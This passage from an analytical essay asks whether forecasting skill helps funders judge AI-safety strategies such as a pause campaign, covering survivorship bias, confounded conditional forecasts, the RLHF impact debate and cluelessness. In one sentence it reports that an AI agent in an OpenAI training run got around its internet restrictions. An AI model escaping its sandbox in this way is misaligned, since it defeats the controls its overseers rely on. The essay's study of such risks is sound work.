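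People also learn mostly from the projects that survive. Suppose 100 organisations try a confrontational strategy and 100 try a quiet one. The confrontational strategy succeeds 20 times, and the 80 organisations that fail lose their donors and close. The quiet strategy succeeds 40 times, and the 60 that fail carry on because quiet work is cheap and rarely embarrasses anyone. The quiet strategy succeeded twice as often, but an adviser who surveys the 120 surviving organisations will find that all the confrontational ones succeeded, compared with 40% of the quiet ones. A larger survey would be just as misleading, because it would still leave out the organisations that closed.

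Funders' own choices further limit what they can learn, since they watch the projects they fund and seldom find out what happened to the ones they rejected. They may also give their favourites advice and introductions. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where a manager gives the chosen candidates excellent mentors and then treats their good performance as evidence that the selection test works.

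Other kinds of feedback make people too pessimistic. Suppose that a certain kind of protest does good 60% of the time, and that funders give up on it if their first attempt goes badly. 40% of funders will give up after one grant and never see the evidence that could change their minds. Hogarth and colleagues call this the "hot stove" effect. Funders whose first attempt went well will keep funding these protests and can find out how often the protests fail.

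Finally, people who make predictions about AI can affect what happens, as the physician did. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the progress they predict. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Companies then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, someone who persuades investors that powerful AI is close may be right partly because the investors believed it.

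If a campaign's warnings persuade governments to prevent an AI disaster, many people will see that no disaster happened and conclude that the campaigners were alarmists. Both the campaigners and their critics would be learning the wrong lesson.

### A choice that people still dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by having people judge its answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), worked on it from 2017 to 2020. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. Some people in AI safety think the work did more harm than good because it helped start a commercial race.

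In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he still stood by his reasons for working on RLHF and didn't find these criticisms persuasive. He thought RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He didn't claim that all RLHF research is good, and said that alignment research should address real alignment problems.

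A critic commenting on the post was baffled by the claim about profits, because RLHF seemed to be nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. The critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

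A commenter in the discussion doubted that the early work made so much difference. John Schulman, whose team the commenter believed had built ChatGPT, would pretty obviously have done the same thing or something equally good, the commenter argued, and if people hadn't adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Another reason to doubt the work's impact, the commenter said, was that most of the follow-up research didn't work very well with GPT-3. If so, starting early may have done less for safety than its supporters had hoped.

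Both sides saw the same events but disagree about what would have happened without the early research, which can greatly change the estimated harm. Suppose the critic's $10 billion is right. If there was a 50% chance that somebody else would have done the work just as soon, the early research was responsible for $5 billion of it in expectation, or $0.5 billion if the chance was 95%. To decide whether the research did good on balance, someone would have to compare the harm with the benefits for safety, which nobody has measured either.

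The years since haven't settled the matter, because we can observe only what happened with RLHF, not what would have happened without it. Someone entering the field can't look up whether early technical work on safety was a good bet, and is likely to pick up an answer from whoever trains them.

### What forecasters can learn about the pace of AI

Forecasters get much better feedback on how fast AI systems improve. Benchmark scores are public and often available within months of a forecast. Participants in the XPT found out within three years that most of them had underestimated progress on several benchmarks, and they could adjust their later forecasts.

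Sarma and colleagues cite another measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Suppose one forecaster expects this length to double every seven months and another expects it to double every twelve. Over two years, the first expects it to grow to about 11 times its starting value and the second expects four times, a large enough difference to show who was closer.

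Even so, this environment isn't entirely kind. When researchers introduced the MMLU benchmark in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to human experts' score of about 90%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. From then on, forecasters could learn little from MMLU and had to hope that what they had already learned from it also applied to newer tests.

Benchmark scores can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Forecasters who practise on such scores may learn to predict them well but still misjudge what the systems can do.

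Forecasts of artificial general intelligence have changed a lot since the XPT. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for the full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116. By 2025, estimates on Metaculus had fallen from about 50 years away to about five. Some forecasters moved their estimates later. In late 2025 Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, changed his from about 2027 to about 2030.

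Sarma and colleagues consider such revisions a healthy sign. The revisions show that forecasters respond to events, but not that the new dates are more accurate. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If they expect to choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people were reacting too slowly. A single large shift could simply reflect a surprise, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

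The researchers' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. Full automation requires companies to adopt the technology after it is invented, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. Sarma and colleagues add that how a question is framed can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the answers changed between surveys.

They think the shift towards earlier dates means more because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But they warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. All these forecasters have been watching the same few companies, so the funder shouldn't count their agreement as separate confirmations.

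80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Metaculus has been effective at predicting near-term political and economic events, and that its question about general AI has nearly 2,000 forecasts. That record is a reason to take the site seriously, but it doesn't show whether the same forecasters can predict when general AI will arrive. As Sarma and colleagues emphasise, such an event has never happened, so nobody has had a chance to learn from being wrong about it.

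It is also unclear whether experts are better at this than other people. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to mistakes in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and reported that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The comparison therefore gives the funder no reason to dismiss experts on timing. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models for most of the drafting and then checked the text, repeated the finding ten years later without the correction, an example of feedback not reaching people who needed it.

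### Why skill at one task may not help with another

A forecaster who expected rapid progress in 2022 has earned some trust about the pace of AI, but not about which strategies work. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually uneven in this way, and that this makes people overconfident because neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends.

Their example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are too cheap. Judging the shares is harder because the price already reflects what other investors know. Similarly, an adviser may be right that AI will be powerful by 2030 but wrong that the pause campaign needs more money, because the value of a grant depends on what other donors, campaigners and governments would do without it.

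It helps to know how fast AI is advancing. If dangerous systems are three years away, a campaign that needs ten years to build support is probably a poor choice. But someone who learns they have less time than they thought still has to choose between protests, quiet lobbying and technical research.

Campaigners get quick feedback on parts of their work, such as whether legislators reply and whether volunteers come back. They may well become good at getting replies and keeping volunteers. But they don't get the same feedback on whether those replies and volunteers eventually make AI safer, so a campaign could get better at attracting attention while doing nothing for safety, or making things worse.

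Hogarth and colleagues suggest creating kind environments artificially. In an earlier experiment, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another, and their probability judgments became quite accurate on problems that people usually get wrong. The funder could try this with da Rui and Fournes's five conditions for an effective pause. At the illustrative 50% for each, only about 31 of 1,000 simulated campaigns would meet all five. Watching nearly all of them fail might persuade someone who had found each condition fairly likely that meeting all five is unlikely. But the simulation would only show what follows from the 50% estimates, so the funder would still need to check those estimates.

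### Averaging people who learned from the same feedback

Suppose the New York hospital had five physicians who all examined tongues with unwashed hands. The average of their predictions would get excellent Brier scores. If the hospital gave more weight to physicians with better records, as the best methods in the IARPA tournament did, it would give the most weight to whoever infected patients most reliably. It couldn't tell from the scores that the examinations were causing the disease. It would have to compare these patients with others the five hadn't touched.

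A panel of AI strategists could have the same problem. Suppose its members have all learned from the 120 surviving organisations in the earlier example. Some have looked at ten and others at fifty, so they disagree about how much better the confrontational strategy is. But none can have found that the quiet strategy did better, because every surviving confrontational organisation succeeded. Averaging the members' estimates would remove their disagreements but still rank the two strategies in the wrong order.

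Adding more forecasters wouldn't help, because they would share the same error. In a wicked environment, more experience can even make the error harder to notice, because newcomers guess in different directions and then converge as they see more of the same filtered cases. A funder who watched the panel over several years would see its members agree more and more, and could easily mistake this for a sign that they were becoming more accurate.

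Averaging would still remove some inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas had no extra information about the patients, but they applied the clinicians' own rules consistently. Averaging several advisers' judgments can reduce the same kind of inconsistency. However, a formula also copies a clinician's consistent mistakes, and Goldberg could measure the improvement only because the patients had independent diagnoses.

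Replacing the advisers with a formula based on outcomes would avoid copying their mistakes. In a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with human judgment, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But Kahneman and Klein say that such a formula needs, among other things, many similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The funder has none of these for the pause campaign.

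Choosing panel members who learned from different cases would probably help more. Someone who has studied successful movements may overrate protest, while someone whose only protest grant went badly may underrate it. Their errors could partly cancel, though they may differ in size. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in historians of technology, econometricians and others from outside the field to challenge shared assumptions. Outsiders will know less about AI, but they are less likely to have learned from the same few organisations.

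The funder could also pay someone to track down the organisations that closed. In the example, adding the 80 missing organisations to the survey would reverse the ranking, whereas additional advisers who had seen only the survivors could not reverse it, however many were consulted.

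## From predicting events to predicting the effects of an action

Suppose the funder finds a panel whose members share no blind spots, and they put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 3%. To decide whether to back the pause campaign, the funder still needs to know how much the grant would change the chance of a pause, and how much a pause would change the chance of a catastrophe. The panel's forecast is consistent with a pause cutting the risk to 2%, which would make the campaign look promising, or raising it to 4%, in which case the funder shouldn't back it.

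The level of risk does limit how much a pause can help. A pause can lower a 0.38% risk by at most 0.38 percentage points, but could raise it by much more. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction therefore has less to gain from a pause than someone who accepts the AI experts' 3%, and should worry relatively more about increasing the risk.

Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some event or action occurs, such as AI timelines under different diplomatic scenarios. These are closer to what the funder needs, but they can still lead the funder to the wrong choice.

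### How a helpful pause can look harmful

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is turning out to be dangerous, with alarming incidents that everyone can see, and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe. Governments are much more likely to pause in the dangerous case.

| | AI is dangerous (20%) | AI is fairly safe (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 50% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 2% |
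| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 30% | 1% |

A pause reduces the risk in both cases. But a forecaster who knows all these numbers would give a higher chance of catastrophe if governments pause than if they don't, because governments pause mostly when AI is dangerous. They pause 14% of the time, and the chance of a pause followed by a catastrophe is 0.10 × 30% + 0.04 × 1%, or 3.04%. The forecast conditional on a pause is therefore 3.04/14, or 21.7%. The same calculation for no pause gives 6.4%. Anyone who read the difference as the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that pausing more than triples the risk.

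If governments paused whatever the situation, the risk would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or 6.8%. If they never paused, it would be 9.6%. So a pause actually lowers the risk by 2.8 percentage points.

The forecaster's conditional forecasts of 21.7% and 6.4% are the right answers to the questions asked, and they have the best expected Brier scores. If everyone on the panel forecast this well, they would all agree, and their average would be just as misleading about the action's effect.

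The bias can also make a useless pause look helpful. If governments pause mainly when they are competent and cooperate well, catastrophes will be rarer after pauses even if the pauses do nothing.

*Futarchy* is a proposal to choose policies by letting people bet on what will happen under each one. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares this with trying to learn whether vitamin D helps people live longer by looking at who dies. People with high levels of vitamin D die less often, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to exercise more. A trader who thought vitamin D did nothing should still bet that people with high levels will live longer. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example, set in the 2016 US presidential election, where a society that follows such markets makes the wrong choice.

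Defenders of these markets reply that the prices only need to rank the options correctly. That is fair when the bias is small, but in the pause example the ranking is wrong too. Another remedy is to promise to decide a few cases by lottery and cancel the bets on all the others, so that the choice in the cases that count doesn't depend on the state of the world. A foundation could choose some of its small grants this way, but governments seem unlikely to decide by lottery whether to pause AI.

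We can already see a link between pauses and danger. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, this followed an incident in which an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Someone who compared months with and without pauses would probably find more trouble around the pauses. PauseAI's plan also depends on turning a triggering event into political action, so if the campaign succeeds, the pause will probably come at a frightening time.

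Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates during the pandemic. A forecaster might expect governments to mandate masks mostly when many people are dying, and so predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they are sure that masks save lives. Their solution is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else the same. The forecaster can then ignore why governments adopt mandates and consider only the effect of masks.

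They subtract this forecast from an ordinary one for the same outcome, but note that the ordinary forecast includes some chance that the government adopts the policy later. In the pause example, the ordinary forecast of catastrophe is 8.6%, so an immediate pause seems to reduce the risk by 1.8 points, instead of the 2.8 points it would show against a forecast that assumes no pause at all. Using that second forecast as the baseline would fix this.

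Nobody can score an answer about what an imaginary policy would have done. Forecasters could score an ordinary conditional forecast about a pause if governments did pause, but nobody will ever observe what would have happened if governments had paused last Tuesday without anything prompting them to.

### How a pause could help or do harm

Supporters of a pause argue that it would give safety researchers more time to learn how to make powerful systems do what people intend. Extra months would help most with work that money can't speed up, such as long experiments or training new researchers. Governments could also use the time to write laws, hire inspectors and negotiate with each other. Passing a bill takes about as long no matter how fast AI is moving, so slowing AI down would give legislatures more chances to act before the technology changes again.

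Opponents of a pause doubt that the extra time would be worth so much. Researchers learn a lot from studying the most capable models, and during a pause they would have only old ones to study. Developers who ignored the pause could take the lead, and they might well be the less careful ones. Capability could also jump suddenly afterwards, because companies would keep getting better chips and finding better algorithms during the pause. If usable computing power doubled every year, the first models after a three-year pause could have eight times as much as the last models before it. Without the pause, people would have had two generations of models in between to learn from.

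A small calculation shows how the sign can depend on competition. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of being first to build a dangerous system, and a careless one has a 30% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company gets there first and 10% if the careless one does, or 6.5% overall. If the careful company pauses to work on safety, it cuts its own risk to 3% but gives its competitor a better chance of winning. Call that chance *x*. The overall risk, in percent, is now

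3(1 − x) + 10x = 3 + 7x

This is lower than 6.5 only if *x* is below 50%. Two people can agree about how dangerous each company is and how much safety work achieves, but still disagree about whether the pause does good, because one thinks *x* would rise to 40% and the other thinks 60%.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change fits this calculation. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing can leave *x* close to 30% when a company is far ahead, but might push it above 50% when the lead is small.

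The obvious objection is that if every company would pause only when it had a significant lead, none would pause in a close race, when competition gives them the most reason to cut corners. Each company would also have to judge its own lead, with a lot of money at stake. But these problems don't show that pausing alone would be safe. It may be that a lone pause does harm and that everyone would be better off if all the companies paused, which is why PauseAI asks for a treaty. With a treaty, *x* depends on who refuses to sign and who cheats.

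The debate of September 2026 was largely about this coordination problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. That makes sense if the company worries about its lead, since evaluators would delay it little, while slowing down alone could set it back a lot. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

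Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. If companies reliably delay their own dangerous models, a general slowdown has drawbacks and adds little safety. If they delay only when doing so does them little harm, a general slowdown may add much more safety. According to CBS News, President Trump said the US wasn't going to put on the brakes. All these people could accept the same probability of catastrophe and still disagree about what to do.

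The funder also needs a forecast of how the grant would affect the chance of a pause, because the campaign could do harm even if a pause would do good, for instance by making the subject so partisan that governments can't agree on anything. If the grant raises the chance of a pause by 0.01 percentage points, and a pause lowers the risk by the 2.8 points in the first example, the grant lowers the risk by about 3 in a million. If the grant lowers the chance by the same amount, it raises the risk by about 3 in a million. The funder would need a forecaster who could get the signs of both effects right.

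### Forecasts of experimental results

Nobody has scored forecasts of effects like these, but researchers have often asked people to predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope compared academic experts' forecasts with the results of 15 treatments meant to make people work harder at a task, either by paying them according to output or by using ideas from psychology. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee that the average will beat so many individuals, so this is good evidence that aggregation also improves forecasts of effects.

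Other findings from the same experiment are less helpful to a funder. Academics who had more citations, held higher rank or worked in the most relevant fields were no more accurate than other academics. Experts as a group were better than nonexperts at predicting how much people would do, but not at ranking the treatments, which is mostly what someone choosing one treatment needs. These scores also measure how close a forecast is to the result, so when an effect is small, a forecast can score well and still get its sign wrong.

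DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied a much wider range of experiments, using 53,298 forecasts from all 100 projects posted on a prediction platform between 2020 and 2024. For the 66 projects that had results, the average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, but people tended to expect effects that were too large. Expertise in the field didn't help. More confident people were less accurate, although confidence had been some guide to accuracy in the earlier experiment. People who did well on one project also tended to do well on others, so forecasting effects seems to be a skill that researchers can detect. A funder could in principle look for advisers with a good record of predicting effects instead of elections and wars.

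Language models are now good at this as well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, and compared the models' forecasts with results released after the models' knowledge cutoffs. She measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of whatever the study measured. For men's height, 0.05 SD would be about a third of a centimetre. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers:

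| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |

Always predicting no effect gave a mean squared error of 0.040, and the model cut that error by nearly half. The models' uncertainty ranges were also fairly accurate. Depending on the model, 65% to 83% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, and only the oldest of the six models clearly missed the target. Running GPT-6 Astra again on the same questions gave almost the same answers, with a correlation of 0.99, so averaging repeated runs would add very little.

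None of this is strong evidence about how well forecasters predict the sign of an effect. Vivalt found relatively few bad effects among the results, so a forecaster who always predicted an improvement would usually have been right. Forecasts are also more likely to have the wrong sign when the predicted effect is small. Half of GPT-6 Astra's errors were larger than 0.053 SD. If these larger errors had been equally common in both directions, an effect forecast at +0.05 SD would have turned out negative roughly a quarter of the time. This is a rough estimate because the model's errors were smaller on some questions than on others. A forecast of +0.5 SD would almost never have had the wrong sign. The sign is hard to forecast mainly when an action's good and bad effects nearly cancel, which may be true of the pause campaign.

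### Predicting a level and predicting a change

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) tested seven messages meant to persuade Americans to wear masks during the pandemic. Among 4,931 Republicans and Democrats, they found no evidence that any of the seven worked better than a baseline message. They then asked 1,034 people, including academics and people who design such messages for a living, to guess the results.

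The forecasters predicted people's attitudes and intentions in response to the baseline message, and whether they would sign and share a pledge. The average forecasts had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual responses. The forecasters also predicted how much each of the seven messages would change those responses. The correlation between the average forecasts and the actual effects was −0.03, so the average forecasts were useless for telling larger effects from smaller ones. Individual forecasts were hardly better. When a forecaster predicted an effect that was larger by one standard deviation, the actual effect was larger by only 0.03.

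Part of this gap comes from the questions. The baseline was easy to predict because everyone knew that Democrats liked masks more than Republicans did. The true effects were so close to zero that the differences between them may have been mostly chance, which nobody can predict. For the same reason, we shouldn't read much into the correlation of −0.63 for the effects on Democrats, although it means that forecasters tended to expect larger effects where the actual effects were smaller. The clearest failure was that every group overestimated how much the messages would achieve, though academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople.

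This is a concern for a funder who picks advisers by their record of predicting events. An adviser might predict very well how many legislators will support a pause next year, as these forecasters predicted attitudes to masks, but have no idea whether a particular campaign would change that number.

### Picking the best programme

Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, define a megastudy as one that tests many treatments at once in one large group of people and measures the same outcome for all of them. That makes it a good test of whether forecasters can choose between options. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) covers 54 four-week programmes to get gym members to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits, by 9 to 27%, and the best one gave people tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8%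 had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would do best.

The judges may not be entirely to blame for their poor predictions. Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, accepts that 61,293 participants sounds like plenty, but doubts how much the study can show across so many programmes. Each programme had about 1,100 participants on average, so the top one may have come first partly by luck. He also wouldn't rely on the results much beyond similar gyms.

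Sample size was less of a problem in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers texted millions of American pharmacy customers about a Covid-19 booster. A plain reminder raised the share who got the booster within 30 days by 1.01 percentage points, and a reminder that also offered a free ride to and from the pharmacy raised it by 0.97. Behavioural scientists and laypeople had both expected the ride offer to do better than the other reminders. The US government had backed a similar free-ride scheme in 2021 but never evaluated it.

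All eight kinds of message in that study worked better than no message, and so did all 22 in an earlier study of flu vaccination that Duckworth and Milkman describe. Anyone who predicts that a reminder will help will therefore get the direction of the effect right. But the pharmacy already had a cheap reminder, so its decision was whether to add the ride. Forecasters expected the ride to produce a gain, but its estimated effect was very slightly below zero and indistinguishable from no effect.

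The funder also needs to know what its money would add. Many people could correctly judge that activism does some good in general but still be wrong that another $200,000 for this organisation would do more good.

### The Covid-19 policy forecasts

One attempt came closer to AI strategy because it concerned national policies in an unfamiliar crisis. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of forecasters with excellent records to estimate how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Under the study's reciprocal scoring, forecasters earned money by predicting the other team's median. They had two weeks, and the final sample was 22 forecasters.

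The two teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, and the least from a $20 billion prize for a vaccine. The combined forecasts suggested that the three measures together would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

Nobody knows how accurate these estimates were, or how many had the wrong sign, because the US didn't adopt the policies as described and nobody could observe the outcomes both with and without each policy. Karger and colleagues could only compare the ranking with later research. Studies found weak effects for banning large gatherings and for contact tracing, which the forecasters had also ranked low. But the forecasters ranked stay-at-home orders above every other single policy, while several studies found weak evidence for them.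 The order in the question was stricter than most real ones, which may explain the difference.

The teams' agreement is also limited evidence that they were accurate, because they were paid to predict each other and could read the same epidemiological models. They also agreed on a poor forecast of total deaths in 2020. Their median was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. That error of about 99,000 is more than twice the largest effect they estimated for any policy. The estimated effects could still have been accurate, because an error that raises or lowers both forecasts equally disappears when one is subtracted from the other. But the funder couldn't assume this would happen for AI, where people who misjudge how dangerous the situation is may also misjudge the value of a pause.

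These estimates also covered only deaths. Closing schools could save lives and still do more harm than good because of the lost education, so even a perfect forecast of deaths under each policy would not settle whether to close them.

### How far these cases are from AI strategy

In nearly all of these studies, someone assigned treatments at random to many people, decided in advance what to measure, and had results within weeks or months. The participants mostly couldn't organise a response. A campaign for a pause would act on a few governments and companies that watch each other closely and would change their plans in response to the campaign. Vivalt could test only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that models extracted from the registered plans, because the rest lacked results that she could match, convert to a common scale and keep. A question about how lobbying affects a treaty would not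 have been among the 1,459.

Still, these forecasts can be useful, as Vivalt points out, because decision-makers often have no experiment to rely on, and a forecast only has to be better than what they would otherwise believe. The funder's alternative to asking a panel is its own hunch, and nothing in these studies suggests that one person's hunch is more accurate than an average. Vivalt also found that models tended to do better when researchers had described their study at greater length. The funder could try giving its panel a similarly detailed description, covering who would sign the treaty, how long the pause would last, what companies could still do, and who would check compliance.

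Forecasters overestimated the effects of mask messages, free rides and the experiments on the prediction platform, and the funder could also correct for this bias. If a panel estimates that the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, the funder should probably assume less. But shrinking the estimate doesn't change its sign, and these studies don't show how to correct a panel that thinks a harmful campaign is helpful.

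### Yes-or-no forecasts and what is at stake

Even if the panel got the causal question right, Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, would object that it had answered the wrong kind of question. He and Tetlock argued in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) that tournaments mostly score yes-or-no forecasts, while people's gains and losses usually depend on how large an event is. A forecaster can be good at predicting whether there will be a war without knowing whether it will kill a thousand people or ten million.

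The difference is small when losses cluster around a typical size, and it can be enormous when a few events cause most of the damage. For one common kind of distribution with very large extremes, the average loss among those above a threshold *K* is

αK / (α − 1)

where a smaller α means more extreme losses. Suppose two threats each have a 5% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage. If α is 3 for the first, such losses average $1.5 billion, and the expected cost is $75 million. If α is 1.1 for the second, they average $11 billion, and the expected cost is $550 million. A forecaster who says 5% for both is exactly right, and someone who spends equally on both threats is making a serious mistake. Estimating α from data is also difficult. An estimate of 1.2 instead of 1.1 would nearly halve the expected cost of the second threat.

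Forecasters can answer part of this objection by asking about several thresholds. The XPT had separate questions about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity, and extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. If we treat these as one person's probabilities, the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction is 1.75%, and the expected share of humanity killed in such events is at least 0.38% + 1.75% × 0.1, or about 0.56%, and at most 2.13%. A question about the death of half of humanity would narrow the range. Deaths are also capped at extinction, while financial losses aren't capped in the same way. If the funder is worried about extinction itself, a yes-or-no forecast is close to the right one.

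The objection is stronger for intermediate steps. The answer to "Will governments sign a treaty to pause AI by 2040?" would be yes for either a six-month promise full of exemptions or a ten-year ban with inspections. The promise might do nothing except let companies save up computing power, while the ban might greatly change the rest of the century. A panel could therefore predict the treaty very accurately and still tell the funder little about whether it would be good. Even for ordinary experiments, the choice of treatment can depend on which part of a forecast people use. When Vivalt picked the most promising 10% of treatments by an optimistic estimate (the 90th percentile) instead of the mean, between 21% and 40% of the picks changed, depending on the model.

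### Cluelessness

Philosophers have a more general reason to doubt that success in forecasting tournaments carries over. The funder presumably wants the grant to do good overall, counting everything it leads to, however far in the future.

Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that even trivial acts have huge unpredictable consequences. If you help someone across the road, you delay a few drivers, change when they get home, and perhaps change which children they have. But you have no more reason to expect these consequences to be bad than good, so she thinks you can ignore them. That reasoning doesn't apply when there are particular reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. For example, saving children's lives in a poor country also affects the size of its population and much that follows from that, and people disagree about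 whether these effects are good. The pause campaign seems a clear case of complex cluelessness, given the arguments about time, competition and later jumps in capability.

Andreas Mogensen develops the idea in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) by considering people whose evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single number, and who reject an option only if some alternative is better across the whole range. He argues that if such people count all the long-run effects, they may be unable to say that giving to a charity that prevents malaria is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

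In the example of the two companies, suppose the evidence supports any value of *x* between 35% and 65%. The careful company's pause then changes the overall risk by between −1.05 and +1.05 percentage points, and the evidence doesn't favour either option. If the panel's estimates of *x* average 45%, the funder will conclude that the pause lowers the risk by 0.35 points, even though the evidence doesn't show whether the pause raises or lowers it. Averaging did something similar for the five advisers, whose mean estimate was positive when the true effect was negative.

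Anthony DiGiovanni, in his essays on unawareness, adds that people haven't thought of many of the consequences that matter, or have thought of them only very vaguely. In 2017, someone trying to list the effects of research on RLHF would hardly have included a race between Google and Microsoft set off by a chatbot. He argues that success on local problems doesn't justify trusting people's judgment about total effects. Forecasters became good at local questions because they could find out when they were wrong and could think of most of what mattered. Nobody has observed the total effect of any action, so nobody has been able to correct their judgment about total effects in the same way.

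One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Suppose an action has 100 equally important effects, each either good (+1) or bad (−1), and the funder knows about ten, of which seven are good and three are bad. If the other 90 are as likely to be good as bad, independently of each other, the action has a little over a 60% chance of doing more good than harm, which is a modest advantage but still a reason to act. But if each of the 90 has a 52.5% chance of being bad, their expected total is −4.5, which outweighs the +4 from the known effects, and the action is expected to do harm. DiGiovanni argues that having no idea which way the unknown effects lean isn't evidence that they are balanced.

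Followers of Ramsey and Savage would answer that the funder has to choose anyway and has nothing better to act on than a best guess of 45% for *x*, however poorly supported. That is reasonable advice for someone who must decide today, but it doesn't show that the guess deserves any trust.

Perhaps the strongest reply is that DiGiovanni's argument applies just as much to refusing the grant, spending the money on malaria or opposing a pause, so it can't be an objection to the campaign in particular. The same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities. DiGiovanni could accept this, since his claim is about what total effects can justify and not about pauses.

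There is also some evidence that forecasters can be skilled at predictions beyond those they got feedback on, as Tetlock's proliferation experts were. But those experts forecast one specified event at a time, whereas evaluating a grant means adding up everything that follows from it. A funder who cares mainly about whether people now alive survive the next few decades has fewer effects to add up, and fewer unknowns among them. The funder still needs to know whether the pause would make that survival more or less likely, which is what supporters and opponents disagree about.

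## Decision methods that ask less of forecasts

Planners working on water supplies, defence and climate change often have to make decisions without agreed probabilities, and they have developed several methods for doing so. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes one of them, robust decision making, as a way to get better decisions without better predictions. A funder who distrusts every estimate of what a pause would do could try using these methods to decide whether to fund the campaign.

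### Finding out where a plan fails

Analysts usually start from a best estimate of the future and look for the plan that suits it. In robust decision making, they start from a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
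2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how a plan would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. The decision-makers consider changes that would prevent some of the failures, and weigh them against their costs.

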